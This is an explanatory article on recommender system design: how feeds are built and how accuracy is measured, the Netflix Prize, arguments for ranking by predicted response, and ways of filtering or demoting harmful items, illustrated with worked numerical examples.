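# Should recommender systems aim at predictive accuracy or also protect users from harmful content?

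## How recommenders choose items and what accuracy measures

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, usually without a search query. The items may be films, songs, products, news stories, job openings or strangers' posts. Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Both companies found that recommendations drove a substantial share of purchases or rentals. Social media companies made recommenders a key part of their services only in the 2010s. A single app may now run several, such as one for the main feed and another for choosing the next video.

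Nearly all recommender systems estimate how a person will respond to each item and use those estimates to choose what to show. People who build and study these systems disagree about what they should aim for. Some think a designer should predict what users will choose or like as accurately as possible, and show them that. Others accept this aim but want filters to keep out harmful material. A third group wants the system to aim from the start at users' welfare, meaning how well their lives go rather than what they click on.

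### From catalogue to screen

*Better Feeds*, an expert report on feed design by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), describes the process as usually having four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

In moderation, the platform removes items that break its rules from the pool before choosing what to show any particular user. How much it has to remove depends on where the items come from. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a news organisation recommending only its own articles has already decided what to publish, whereas anyone can post on social media without prior review. The paper, several of whose authors worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, is a good guide to ordinary industry practice.

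The next step is candidate generation, in which a fast, rough method cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand items that might suit the user. The full pool may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely while a feed loads. One common method represents the user and every item as points in a mathematical space, placed so that users are close to the items they tend to like, and picks the nearest items. Some systems keep more. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026), a paper on LinkedIn's system, describes a first cut from billions of documents to tens of thousands, which a model then scores within about 120 milliseconds. The first cut doesn't need to be precise as long as it keeps the good items, because a slower, more accurate model then ranks the remaining items.

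For each candidate, that model predicts how likely the user is to click, like, comment or watch for a long time. The system combines these predictions into one score, typically a weighted sum, and ranks the candidates by it.

Re-ranking then adjusts the order by comparing the items with each other. If a user often likes one poster's jokes, everything that poster writes will get a high score, and without re-ranking the user's feed would contain little else. Moehring and colleagues note that a narrow feed may be more engaging for a while but make the service worse for the user in the long term.

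X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually detailed public example. It released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. The accompanying notes (X, 2026) describe a system that gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the wider network. It drops duplicates, old posts, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a post, from liking it to blocking its author. The system computes a score from these predictions, lowers it for authors who appear repeatedly, and selects the top posts. A last check removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, questions how much the release clarifies, since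 X published only part of the code and the role of its Grok AI model in setting priorities remains unknown. The notes are therefore better evidence of the order of the steps than of why a given post appears.

Engineers are now partly merging the stages. *OmniPreRank* (2026), a paper on advertising, describes one model that quickly scores all candidates, drops most of them, and continues the computation for the rest. Business rules still help decide which candidates pass the first round, so designers can intervene at that point.

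### Where a designer can filter or demote

A filter makes an item ineligible for recommendation, whatever its predicted appeal. Demotion lowers the item's score so that it appears less often. Neither deletes the item, although people arguing about "censorship" often treat both as deletion.

The bluntest filter is moderation, which removes an item from the service for everyone. A platform can also leave an item up but not recommend it, so people who look for it can still find it. Facebook's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020) take this approach to potentially sensitive content because recommendations come from accounts the user never chose to follow. TikTok said in a submission to Jersey's parliament that it bans some content, limits some to adults, keeps some out of its "For You" feed, and lets users filter out words and content they don't want to see.

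Filters can run early or late. X's published system filters out posts with the user's muted words before scoring and checks for violence and gore after selection. Saving computation is one plausible reason to put a check last, since far fewer posts then need it.

Recommenders demote items at the scoring step or just after. Demotion suits uncertain cases. Instagram, for example, removes posts that break its rules, but shows posts lower in the feed when it predicts that they probably break them and has not confirmed it. The effect on a post's spread is hard to predict. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% cut in the chance that users would see a post barely changed how far it spread through a network, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The effect on a single viewer is simpler, because the item just sits further down the feed, where a person who scrolls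 for long enough may still see it.

### How engineers measure accuracy

Researchers first used "accuracy" to mean how well a recommender predicts people's ratings. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004), a survey of the methods then in use, describes the usual test. Researchers take ratings that people have already given, hide some of them, let the software learn from the rest, and have it predict the hidden ones. This offline test on held-out data is quick and cheap, and it needs no live users. If the ratings are dated, researchers can also go through them in order, predicting each one from only the earlier ratings.

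They then need a measure of the gap between prediction and truth. For star ratings a common one is root mean squared error:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² ]

N is the number of hidden ratings, pᵢ is the predicted rating for item i, and rᵢ is the rating the user gave. Suppose the software predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films and the user gave them 5, 3 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2. Their squares add up to 5, so the result is the square root of 5/3, or about 1.29 stars. Lower is better. Squaring gives large errors more weight, since an error of two stars adds four to the sum and an error of one star adds one.

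Most users never see a predicted rating, however. They see a short list, and an error about a film in four-thousandth place does them no harm. For lists, researchers use precision at k, the share of the first k items that are relevant to the user:

Precision at k = (relevant items among the first k) / k

If the user likes four of the first ten films, precision at 10 is 0.4. Researchers have to decide which items count as "relevant". With data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, they usually counted films rated 4 or 5 as relevant and those rated lower as not relevant.

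Precision at k ignores the order of items within the list. Normalized discounted cumulative gain gives each relevant item less credit the further down the list it appears, then divides the total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, lists this measure among those that ranking models directly optimise.

A serious limitation of offline tests is that they can check a recommendation only if the user has rated that item, and most users have rated very few. Herlocker and colleagues describe an obscure item with only one rating, a perfect 5. A simple algorithm may predict a 5 for everyone and put the item at the top of every list. A test that skips unrated items will miss this mistake because nobody else has rated the item. Offline tests also can't show whether people would prefer one system to another, which takes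 an experiment with live users.

Predictive accuracy also seems to have a limit. Herlocker and colleagues noticed that many new algorithms for predicting film ratings had an average error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, and that old and new algorithms did about equally well once researchers had tuned each as well as they could. People who rate the same film twice often give it different scores, and software can hardly predict a person's ratings more accurately than the person repeats them.

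### From ratings to engagement

Ratings are scarce because they take effort, while data on behaviour is plentiful. Herlocker and colleagues already distinguished explicit ratings, which a user enters, from implicit ones, which the software infers from what the user plays or buys. The large platforms have since moved heavily towards implicit ratings, and they predict engagement, which is measured behaviour on a service, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time.

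Platforms changed how they choose items in steps. Netflix at first predicted how many stars a viewer would give a film, which was also the task in the million-dollar Netflix Prize of 2006. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails had become ubiquitous. In 2010, Facebook used a formula set by its engineers, which gave points for recent posts and for friends the user had interacted with recently. Machine learning later replaced the formula, and by 2018 the feed depended on the predicted probabilities that the user would like, comment on or reshare each post.

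Recommenders rely on engagement largely because it can be measured immediately. A company may care about its users' long-term happiness, but it can't easily trace that happiness to a single post. It can see at once whether a user clicked on each item shown. According to an estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. A model uses records like this to predict a user's response to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts.

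Engineers still test predictions against data they have held back, but the data are now clicks or viewing sessions instead of ratings. A "relevant" item used to be one the user had praised, and now it is often one the user opened or kept watching. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else, which leaves open how strong the correlation is.

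### Accuracy and the objective

The accuracy of a prediction is separate from how the system uses it, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a model predicts a 0.70 chance that a user will watch a video. The model is accurate if, over many predictions of 0.70, users watch about seven times in ten. The company decides whether the 0.70 should move the video up the list when it chooses an objective, the quantity the system uses to rank items. An online shop can use accurate predictions of what people will buy to rank items by expected profit. A video service could use an equally accurate model to hold back videos it expects a user to watch at three in the morning.

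Designers also choose what to predict. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube has surveyed viewers about their satisfaction with past recommendations. Software can learn to predict these answers, and its predictions can be right or wrong, just like predictions of clicks. Protecting users also requires accuracy. A filter against videos that encourage self-harm relies on a model to recognise them, and an inaccurate model will let some through and block videos about recovery.

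So nobody in this dispute has reason to want worse predictions. "Accuracy as the aim" here means, more narrowly, showing people what they are predicted to respond to most. This aim clearly suits online shopping. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, observe that a shop may define a good recommendation as one that ends in a purchase, which makes recommending essentially a prediction problem. They contrast this with a system meant to support a decision, such as a choice of hotel, where a good recommendation is harder to define because it depends on the user's goals and ability to decide.

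### Harmful, inappropriate and illegal content

Illegal content is content that a country's law forbids. Some of it, such as a pirated film, may not harm the person who sees it, and a good deal of legal content does harm people. A platform generally has to remove illegal items regardless of what its recommender aims at, so the dispute about objectives is mostly about legal content.

Harmful content means items likely to leave the user who sees them worse off, such as material encouraging self-harm or eating disorders. Inappropriate content is unsuitable for a user because of their age, culture or values, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a teetotaller may object to whisky adverts without being harmed by them. Milano and colleagues describe two early proposals for handling inappropriate items. One filtered items using a database of a region's accepted cultural norms, and the other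 let each user adjust an "ethical filter" to their own preferences.

Harmful and inappropriate content overlap most on questions of age. YouTube's *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content* explains that the company restricts some videos on this subject to adults because younger viewers may be more likely to imitate them. In rules released in April 2024 and since revised, TikTok (2024) banned content that showed or promoted disordered eating. It allowed content showing potentially harmful weight management, but only for adults and outside the "For You" feed.

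Some harm comes from how people use a product or who contacts them on it, rather than from any one item. Moehring and colleagues list harmful use separately from harmful content, since a person may lose sleep or feel unable to stop watching even if every video is harmless. Filtering individual items doesn't prevent this. Their list also includes contact with people who harass or make unwanted sexual advances, which a recommender can contribute to by suggesting the account or group.

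Recommendations can also harm people other than the user. A post that incites violence may endanger others but not its reader, and a false claim about vaccines can injure both the reader and the reader's neighbours. The choice between accuracy and protection most directly affects the person who receives the recommendation, since the system predicts that person's behaviour, and defenders of ranking by prediction appeal to what that person wants. Milano and colleagues add that putting someone at risk can wrong them even if nothing bad comes of it. They compare this to a doctor's negligence, which is wrong even if the patient recovers.

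### A teenager and five videos

Stray and colleagues consider a system that can infer that a user has an eating disorder, where research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. They ask whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to withhold the videos if the user has expressed a wish to see them.

In an invented example, a teenager has been watching diet videos, and five candidate videos have reached the ranking stage. The model has predicted the chance that the teenager will watch each one. The platform also has an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the risk that watching each video would leave the teenager worse off.

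| Video | Predicted chance of watching | Estimated risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-dieting video | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| Fitness challenge | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Recipe | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Comedy | 0.42 | 0 |
| Football | 0.30 | 0 |

The chances in this example are set high to keep the arithmetic easy. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that real engagement rates are below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The risk column is less certain than the chances of a watch, because platforms can record what people watch but often have no record of harm. The same dieting video might also do little harm to a healthy adult, so a single risk score for each video would not be enough.

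Ranking by prediction uses only the first column of numbers. It puts the extreme-dieting video first, followed by the fitness challenge, the recipe, the comedy and the football. If the screen has room for three videos and a watched video counts as relevant, the expected precision at 3 is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.60, which is higher than for any other three. If the teenager watches the dieting video, that counts as a success for the recommender, just as watching the recipe would.

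## The case for accuracy as the primary aim

Few people argue on principle that a recommender should simply show users whatever the model predicts they will choose, but many researchers have worked as if it should. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) is a rare publication that calls accuracy the most important measure of quality, on the grounds that recommending is about understanding users and suggesting what they really like. The same passage concedes that very accurate systems aren't always good. Amatriain, Castells and colleagues (2012), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Recommendation Utility Evaluation*, described the error in predicting hidden ratings as by far the dominant offline test, but also described a general consensus that it was far from enough. Yet according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), researchers still mostly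 judge recommenders by clicks, precision and similar measures, and treat what users do as the truth about what satisfies them.

The pure position is more a research habit than a doctrine. There is still a good case for it, pieced together from people who build and study these systems, including some critics of the position.

### Five arguments for accuracy

Users know what they want better than an engineer does. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who worked at Netflix, made a commercial version of this argument. They reasoned that because the company's revenue came only from monthly fees and members could easily cancel, maximising revenue was roughly the same as maximising the value members got. On this view, the company needs no theory of what is good for its customers, because they keep judging the service for themselves and will leave if the recommendations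 are bad enough.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt trusted what members did over what anyone said, including themselves. They observed that customers ask for as much choice as possible, but that a few good options work better. They also compared two rows of suggestions for people who had watched *House of Cards*. One row looked more relevant because it included the original version of the series, but the other, which gave more weight to popular titles, did better in a live test. When two competing versions of the software each produced a ranking for one of the authors, even that author couldn't tell which was better.

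This argument is weaker for a service that charges its users nothing. Koene, Perez Vallejos and colleagues note in *Ethics of personalized information filtering* that free services compete on how easily users can find something that satisfies their current desires, which gives these services a reason to predict well. But advertisers provide the money, which Koene and colleagues see as creating a serious conflict of interest. A cancelled subscription also reflects a user's view of the whole service, so it is little evidence about any one film. And the argument assumes that people's choices are a reliable guide to what is good for them, which critics dispute.

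Researchers can also measure and compare accuracy, whereas people disagree about what welfare and harm are. Jannach and Bauer (2020) criticize the field's reliance on accuracy in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, but they grant that its standard test is repeatable and works in any domain. Two laboratories can test their software on the same hidden ratings and see whose predictions are closer. It would be harder for them to determine whether a dieting video had harmed a teenager, because they would have to follow the viewer, decide what counts as harm and estimate what would have happened without the video. Kompan (2026), in *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*, a report from the Slovak research project HERMES, lists the lack of established metrics for many human values among the obstacles to designing for them.

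Being easy to measure doesn't make an aim worth pursuing, but if a company can't measure how well it meets its aim, neither it nor outsiders can tell whether a change to the software made things worse.

Another argument is that a designer who only predicts imposes no values. Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, another paper from inside Netflix, says the company recommends a title "because it matches the information we have from you" and not because it suits the business. An engineer who despises reality television can still build a system that recommends it to people who love it. The argument appeals to people who dislike paternalism (limiting people's choices for their own good).

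Any ranking steers users, even one based only on prediction, because, as Koene and colleagues point out, people pick the first items on a list much more often than those far down. They accept this steering if the user knows the ranking criteria and agrees to them. That leaves the more modest argument that ranking by prediction imposes fewer values than the alternatives, as long as users understand and accept it. Netflix's designers sensibly chose to do more than predict. Amatriain explains that many parts of the system aimed at diversity as well as accuracy, partly because several people with different tastes may share an account.

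A fourth argument is that moderators and lawmakers should decide what may appear, so that ranking can remain a prediction task. This division has some attractions, since a moderation rule applies to everyone, a company can publish it, and voters can remove lawmakers but not ranking engineers. But it is more an assumption in the way engineers work than a principle that anyone defends at length. Netflix comes closest to it in practice. Its main ranking algorithm, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe it, orders the whole catalogue, or a genre within it, for each member, and Netflix licensed or commissioned everything in that catalogue.

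An open platform hasn't made that choice for most of its items. Moderation also treats an item the same way for every viewer, but the extreme-dieting video in the earlier example may be harmless to most adults and bad for one teenager. Facebook and TikTok evidently don't accept the division, since both allow some material that they don't recommend. Who should be legally responsible for a ranking is a separate dispute.

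The last argument is that people benefit from finding what suits them. A typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, according to consumer research that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt cite. Without a good ranking, most of a large catalogue is effectively unavailable to that person. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt used an "effective catalogue size" to measure how widely members' viewing was spread. It is close to 1 if nearly all viewing goes to one video and equals the number of videos if all are watched equally. In one comparison, personal ranking made it about four times as large as ranking by popularity did. They admit that random suggestions would spread viewing too, so it matters more that members also played a larger share of the titles the system offered them. They estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix over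 a billion dollars a year by reducing cancellations.

A later study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimates how much of the benefit comes from prediction. Any title gains viewers by sitting at the top of a screen, so the study separates this effect from the effect of showing the title to the right people. It uses a statistical model of viewers' choices, checked against an experiment that randomly altered recommendations. Most of the extra viewing came from good targeting. Titles of middling popularity gained the most, which makes sense because people find the hits anyway and very few want the most obscure titles. Five of the authors had worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. The study also measures how much people watched, which is weaker evidence of benefit than whether they were glad they did.

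*Do recommender systems benefit users?* (2015) used a simple model in which users either choose products themselves or follow recommendations. The system matched users to products well when it had enough information about their tastes. It could become ineffective if users relied on it too heavily, presumably because it then had few independent choices to learn from.

### The Netflix Prize

The accuracy programme peaked between 2006 and 2009. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) give a full account in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*. On 2 October 2006 Netflix released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 users had given to nearly 18,000 films, and offered a million dollars for better predictions. Almost 99% of the possible user-film pairs had no rating.

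Contestants had to predict about 2.8 million further ratings, which Netflix kept secret. Netflix scored the predictions by root mean squared error, where lower is better. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on half of the secret ratings, but the prize depended on the other half, so nobody could win by adjusting their software to the leaderboard.

| Method | Error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | about 1.05 |
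| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9525 |
| Target for the prize | 0.8572 |
| Winning entry | 0.8567 |

The Netflix Prize required a 10% cut in the error of Cinematch, Netflix's recommender system. More than 50,000 people took part. Entries were tested on data split into two halves, one for the leaderboard and one to decide the prize. On 26 July 2009, a team named BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted an entry that cut the error by 10.06%, to 0.8567, on the half that decided the prize. Twenty minutes later, a rival team, The Ensemble, submitted an entry with the same score. The two differed only in the fifth decimal place, which the rules ignored, so the earlier entry won.

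Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reported that Netflix said on the day of the award that the improvement meant customers were twice as satisfied with its recommendations. Amatriain later wrote, more soberly, that Netflix had wanted better recommendations and chose rating error as a proxy because it was easier to evaluate and quantify.

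Netflix got useful algorithms from the contest, mostly from its first year. The team that won the 2007 progress prize worked for more than 2,000 hours and combined 107 algorithms to cut the error by 8.43%. Netflix took the two best. One was matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every film a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. The other was a kind of neural network. Their errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990 respectively, and a simple blend of the two reduced the error to 0.88. Netflix's engineers adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and put them into service.

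The winning entry in the Netflix Prize was a blend of hundreds of models, and Netflix never used it in full. The company tested some of the entry's new methods, but the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering effort. By then Netflix was also losing interest in predicting ratings. When it mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. With streaming, it could see what people played, on which device and where they stopped watching.

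Amatriain gives a simple formula that shows how predicted ratings lost their central place:

Score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ come from past behaviour, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the order. Suppose the weights are 5 and 1 and b is zero. A hit with a popularity of 0.9 and a predicted rating of 3.5 scores 8, while an obscure film with a popularity of 0.2 and a predicted rating of 4.5 scores 5.5. The hit ranks first because the member is more likely to play it, even though they would probably rate it lower. The real system used many more inputs. By the time of *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experimental study on the service, Netflix was optimising for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether members stay in the long term.

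### How accurate can a prediction get?

The contestants needed about two more years to get from 8.43% to just over 10%, perhaps partly because there was little room left to improve. Feuerverger and colleagues judge that a 10% improvement was close to the best anyone could achieve with this data. Herlocker and colleagues had suspected such a limit in 2004 because people's ratings are inconsistent, and called it a "magic barrier".

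The effect of this inconsistency is easy to see if one splits a rating into the user's settled opinion and a random wobble. If the wobble has nothing to do with the prediction, then:

(measured error)² = (error about the settled opinion)² + (size of the wobble)²

Because people rate inconsistently, even a perfect model of someone's opinions would show a measured error as large as that inconsistency. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the inconsistency in the Netflix data was 0.8 stars. Cinematch's measured error of 0.9525 would then correspond to an error of about 0.52 in predicting people's real opinions, and the winner's 0.8567 to an error of about 0.31. The 10% reduction in measured error would therefore mean a reduction of about 40% in the error in predicting real opinions.

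The barrier means that small gains run out, not that they are worthless. It also means that nobody can tell from a leaderboard how much a gain is worth to a user. Herlocker and colleagues wondered whether users would notice if the average error fell by a hundredth of a star.

### Accurate but not useful

The best-known criticism of the focus on accuracy came from within the field and did not concern harm. In *Being accurate is not enough*, McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued that this narrow focus had been misguided and even detrimental to the field, because the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* repeats the standard example of a traveller who gets recommendations for places she has already visited, which match her tastes but are of no use to her.

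Herlocker and colleagues had already listed things people want from a recommender that the usual tests don't measure. Lawyers looking for precedents need to find every relevant case, so a list with ten good ones at the top may still not be enough. Some people just enjoy browsing. Others look up their favourite films to check whether they can trust the system, and a recommender that offers only unfamiliar titles may fail that check.

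Jannach and Bauer add that a correct prediction can be worthless to the company too. A shop gains little by recommending something the customer would have bought anyway, and may lose the sale of something else. More broadly, they argue that researchers commit the McNamara fallacy of deciding by whatever is easy to count. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary said to have relied too much on such figures in the Vietnam War. Of the 117 papers on recommenders they examined from two leading AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, over 92% relied entirely on offline tests. Nearly three in four papers did so even at the field's own specialist conference.

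Offline tests do not reliably predict how a recommender will perform with real users. Netflix relied on them heavily, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found them less predictive of live tests than they would have liked. An offline test assumes that members would have played the same videos whatever the system had shown them. A new algorithm with very different suggestions will look bad, because few members have played titles they never saw. This bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. *Do recommender systems benefit users?* points out that earlier recommendations influenced the choices in the data, so an algorithm similar to the earlier one gets credit for predicting choices that recommendations helped to produce.

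Nearly twenty years after McNee and colleagues, *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argued that little had changed. Its title refers to a 2011 blog post in which Amatriain complained that researchers treat star ratings as if the gaps between them were equal. Squared error depends on that assumption, yet a user may see a much bigger difference between two stars and three than between four and five. Researchers have since largely moved from measuring errors in ratings to measuring the quality of ranked lists. Said and colleagues think the real mistake remains, because researchers still score systems on how well they reproduce what people did in the past. Even in research on evaluation itself, according to a review they cite, 32% of papers used a single measure and nearly half used a single data set.

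Accuracy may not be easy to compare. Widely used testing programs can give significantly different results for the same algorithm with matching settings. Most papers report a single run, although the random starting point can change the result, and the variation from such choices is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper claims. Researchers with other aims have similar trouble, however. KInIT's *Project HERMES*, a summary by the institute that ran the project, describes five publications on recommenders with several objectives in which researchers had reused the same code and repeated its errors.

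### Would a better measure answer the objection?

A defender of accuracy can reply that these are complaints about bad measures. If the traveller already knows the places on her list, the test should count only places that are new to her. For the lawyers, researchers can use recall, the share of all relevant items that the system finds, instead of precision. The shop can predict how much difference a recommendation makes:

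Gain from recommending = chance of purchase if shown − chance of purchase if not shown

Suppose a regular customer has a 90% chance of buying coffee if the shop recommends it and an 88% chance if it doesn't. For a grinder, the chances are 30% and 10%. Ranking by the chance of purchase puts the coffee first, but ranking by how much a recommendation raises that chance puts the grinder first, because the increase is 20 percentage points for the grinder and 2 for the coffee. More accurate predictions improve both rankings.

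This reply seems right about usefulness. Even Jannach and Bauer call it "very reasonable" to assume that more accurate algorithms produce better rankings and so make good items easier to find, though they object to stopping at accuracy. Better measures need better data, which is hard to get. Said and colleagues note that statistical corrections for what an old system showed people can't establish whether they would have liked something they never saw. Researchers can ask users directly, but that is hard on a large scale. Live tests are slow. Netflix ran its own for two to six months, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that, if about half the members in a test stayed, each group would need some two million people to detect a difference in retention of a tenth of a percentage point.

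The reply also requires someone to decide that new places count for more than familiar ones, or that staying subscribed matters more than pressing play. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt faced this problem when they considered how long members take to start a video. A shorter time might mean better suggestions, but a longer time might mean that members had better information, skipped some poor choices and ended up happier. They said they could not judge which changes in this number were improvements, and more accurate predictions would not have settled the question. A designer who picks a measure because it is better for users is already judging what is good for them, and can no longer claim to impose no values.

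### What developers and outsiders favoured

People's views on what a recommender should aim for seem to depend partly on their jobs. The HERMES researchers worked with one e-commerce company and surveyed three groups: business staff, technical staff and outsiders whom the system might affect. Participants rated 31 values, from a list by Stray and colleagues, on a five-point scale. The researchers used each group's top ten to write scenarios in which values conflicted, then discussed these with each group in a separate three-hour workshop.

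According to KInIT, developers leaned towards values they could turn into software, such as transparency, accuracy and explainability. Business staff stressed the organisation's goals and efficiency. The outsiders cared more about users' well-being and effects on society, and wanted ethical safeguards. Kompan gives no participant numbers, and a single company can't show how common this pattern is. *Practitioners Versus Users* found similar tensions in interviews with 20 users and 10 practitioners, who differed over how to interpret and evaluate values such as recommendation quality and privacy.

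The developers' preference fits both the argument from measurement and Jannach and Bauer's complaint about counting what is easy to count, since accuracy is among the few values on such a list with a ready-made score. But none of the groups seems to have wanted prediction alone. The workshops produced a checklist that, Kompan reports, all the groups validated. One item is that the system should not recommend a defined set of mature content, even if the site sells it. When Kompan applied the checklist to Martinus, a Slovak online bookshop, the shop had no such rule.

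## The case for filtering out harmful items

A recommender system can be wrong to suggest an item even when it correctly predicts that a person will like it. Tang and Winoto (2016) express this view in the title of their paper, *I should not recommend it to you even if you will like it*. People who hold this view accept ranking a list by predicted response, provided that everything on the list is fit to recommend to the person who will see it.

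Tang and Winoto describe two parents and their children, aged 15 and 12, who share an account with a film service. The parents rate war and action films highly, so the service suggests *The Kite Runner* and *Mission Impossible 4*. Both are rated PG-13, which cautions parents of children under 13, and *The Kite Runner* contains the rape of a child. Tang and Winoto call the films "algorithmically appropriate but not ethically appropriate". *AI & Agency*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, reproduces the example.

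Separate profiles for each viewer, which a defender of accuracy might propose, would solve only part of the problem. They would help with *The Kite Runner*, which a 12-year-old probably wouldn't choose. But he may well love *Mission Impossible*, and a more accurate profile would then make the service more likely to recommend it. Tang and Winoto's conclusion about the family is milder than their title. They object to recommending the films without a warning, and a label would meet that objection without removing anything.

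### What people think unfit to recommend

Tang and Winoto also tested whether users consider ethics when judging items. They took films, books and games with potentially harmful content, varied several moral factors in that content, and asked 111 people how appropriate it would be to recommend the items to teenagers and to adult couples. The participants did consider ethics, and they were more averse to some elements than to others. Gender was a key factor in their judgments, as in earlier studies. In *The ethics of a recommendation system*, an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, Winoto and Tang (2014) wrote that users attach "ethical utility" to items, which suggests that a system could estimate this utility alongside enjoyment.

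If men and women judge the same film differently, a single filter will suit some users badly. Aversion also comes in degrees, which is a reason not to label items simply "fit" or "unfit". But the experiment was a pilot, and its participants judged what other people should see, which may differ from what they want to see themselves. A judgment that something is inappropriate is also not evidence that it does harm. People can find a harmless film distasteful, or see nothing wrong with a dieting video that would hurt a vulnerable teenager. Tang and Winoto believe that users will trust a system more if they find its recommendations ethically appropriate, but they do not present this as a finding.

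### Early designs

Souali and colleagues (2011) developed the filter that Milano and colleagues describe, which drops recommendations that conflict with an "ethical database" of a region's cultural norms. Users don't have to set anything up, so it helps people who never open a settings page. But everyone in the region gets the same filter, so it doesn't help a teetotaller in a wine-growing region, and it removes items that someone who rejects the local norms would like to see. A government could also misuse such a filter to keep politically sensitive material from its citizens.

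Tang and Winoto's two-layer design leaves the choice to the user. An ordinary recommender first predicts what the user is likely to enjoy, and a filter then screens the results against ethical preferences that the user has set and can adjust. This fits their finding that people differ. But it also makes users responsible for protecting themselves, and a teenager drawn to extreme dieting is unlikely to switch on a filter against it. Milano and colleagues point out another problem, that the settings themselves reveal personal information. Someone who blocks material about self-harm tells the company that the subject may distress them.

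Paraschakis wanted users of online shops to control much more than content. He saw ethical problems in how shops profile users, publish data, design their algorithms and interfaces, and run experiments on customers. His proposed controls would let shoppers decide how a shop uses their data, opt out of experiments and filter out marketing bias. Shoppers could also remove content censorship, which Paraschakis counts among the risks of recommenders, so they could undo a filter that somebody else had imposed. It is hard to say whether shops would adopt these controls. For his 2018 thesis, *Algorithmic and Ethical Aspects of Recommender Systems in e-Commerce*, he surveyed more than 30 e-commerce platforms because it was unclear how far businesses adopt researchers' algorithms.

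In the bachelor's thesis *The ethics of recommender systems*, Valkenburg (2021) combines several of these ideas in a "secondary ethical layer" that filters recommendations by cultural and personal preferences and accounts for their effects on other people. Valkenburg concludes that the layer could deal with inappropriate content and some kinds of bias, but that users would still not know why the system had recommended something.

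### The filter as a constraint

All these filters limit what the recommender may choose from and leave its aim alone. One can write this as a constrained choice:

Choose the k items with the largest total p(i), using only items for which h(i) < t

Here p(i) is the predicted chance that this user will respond to item i, h(i) is the estimated risk that the item would harm this user, and t is the threshold. The system first drops every item for which h(i) is at or above t, then ranks the rest by p(i) as before.

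In the earlier example, a teenager's feed has room for three of five videos. The table shows the results with no filter and with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3. The expected number of harmful watches is the sum of each video's chance of being watched times its risk. The extreme-dieting video, for example, contributes 0.70 × 0.9, or 0.63.

| Threshold | Videos shown | Expected watches | Expected harmful watches |
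|---|---|---|---|
| None | Extreme dieting, fitness, recipe | 1.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | Fitness, recipe, comedy | 1.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | Recipe, comedy, football | 1.22 | 0.05 |

Expected precision at 3 falls from 0.60 to 0.51 with a threshold of 0.5, and to 0.41 with a threshold of 0.3. The first threshold loses 0.28 expected watches and prevents 0.63 expected harmful ones, which seems worthwhile. Lowering it to 0.3 loses another 0.30 and prevents only 0.24 more harmful ones. That may still be worth doing if the fitness challenge could cause serious injury, but the formula can't be used to choose the threshold, because it takes t as given.

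A filter keeps a harmful video out however high its predicted chance of being watched, but demotion may not. Suppose the system subtracts half of each video's risk from that chance. The dieting video then scores 0.70 − 0.45, or 0.25, and drops to last place. But if the teenager becomes more absorbed in dieting and the predicted chance rises to 0.95, the score becomes 0.50 and the video returns to the top. With a penalty like this, the people most strongly drawn to harmful material are the most likely to be shown it.

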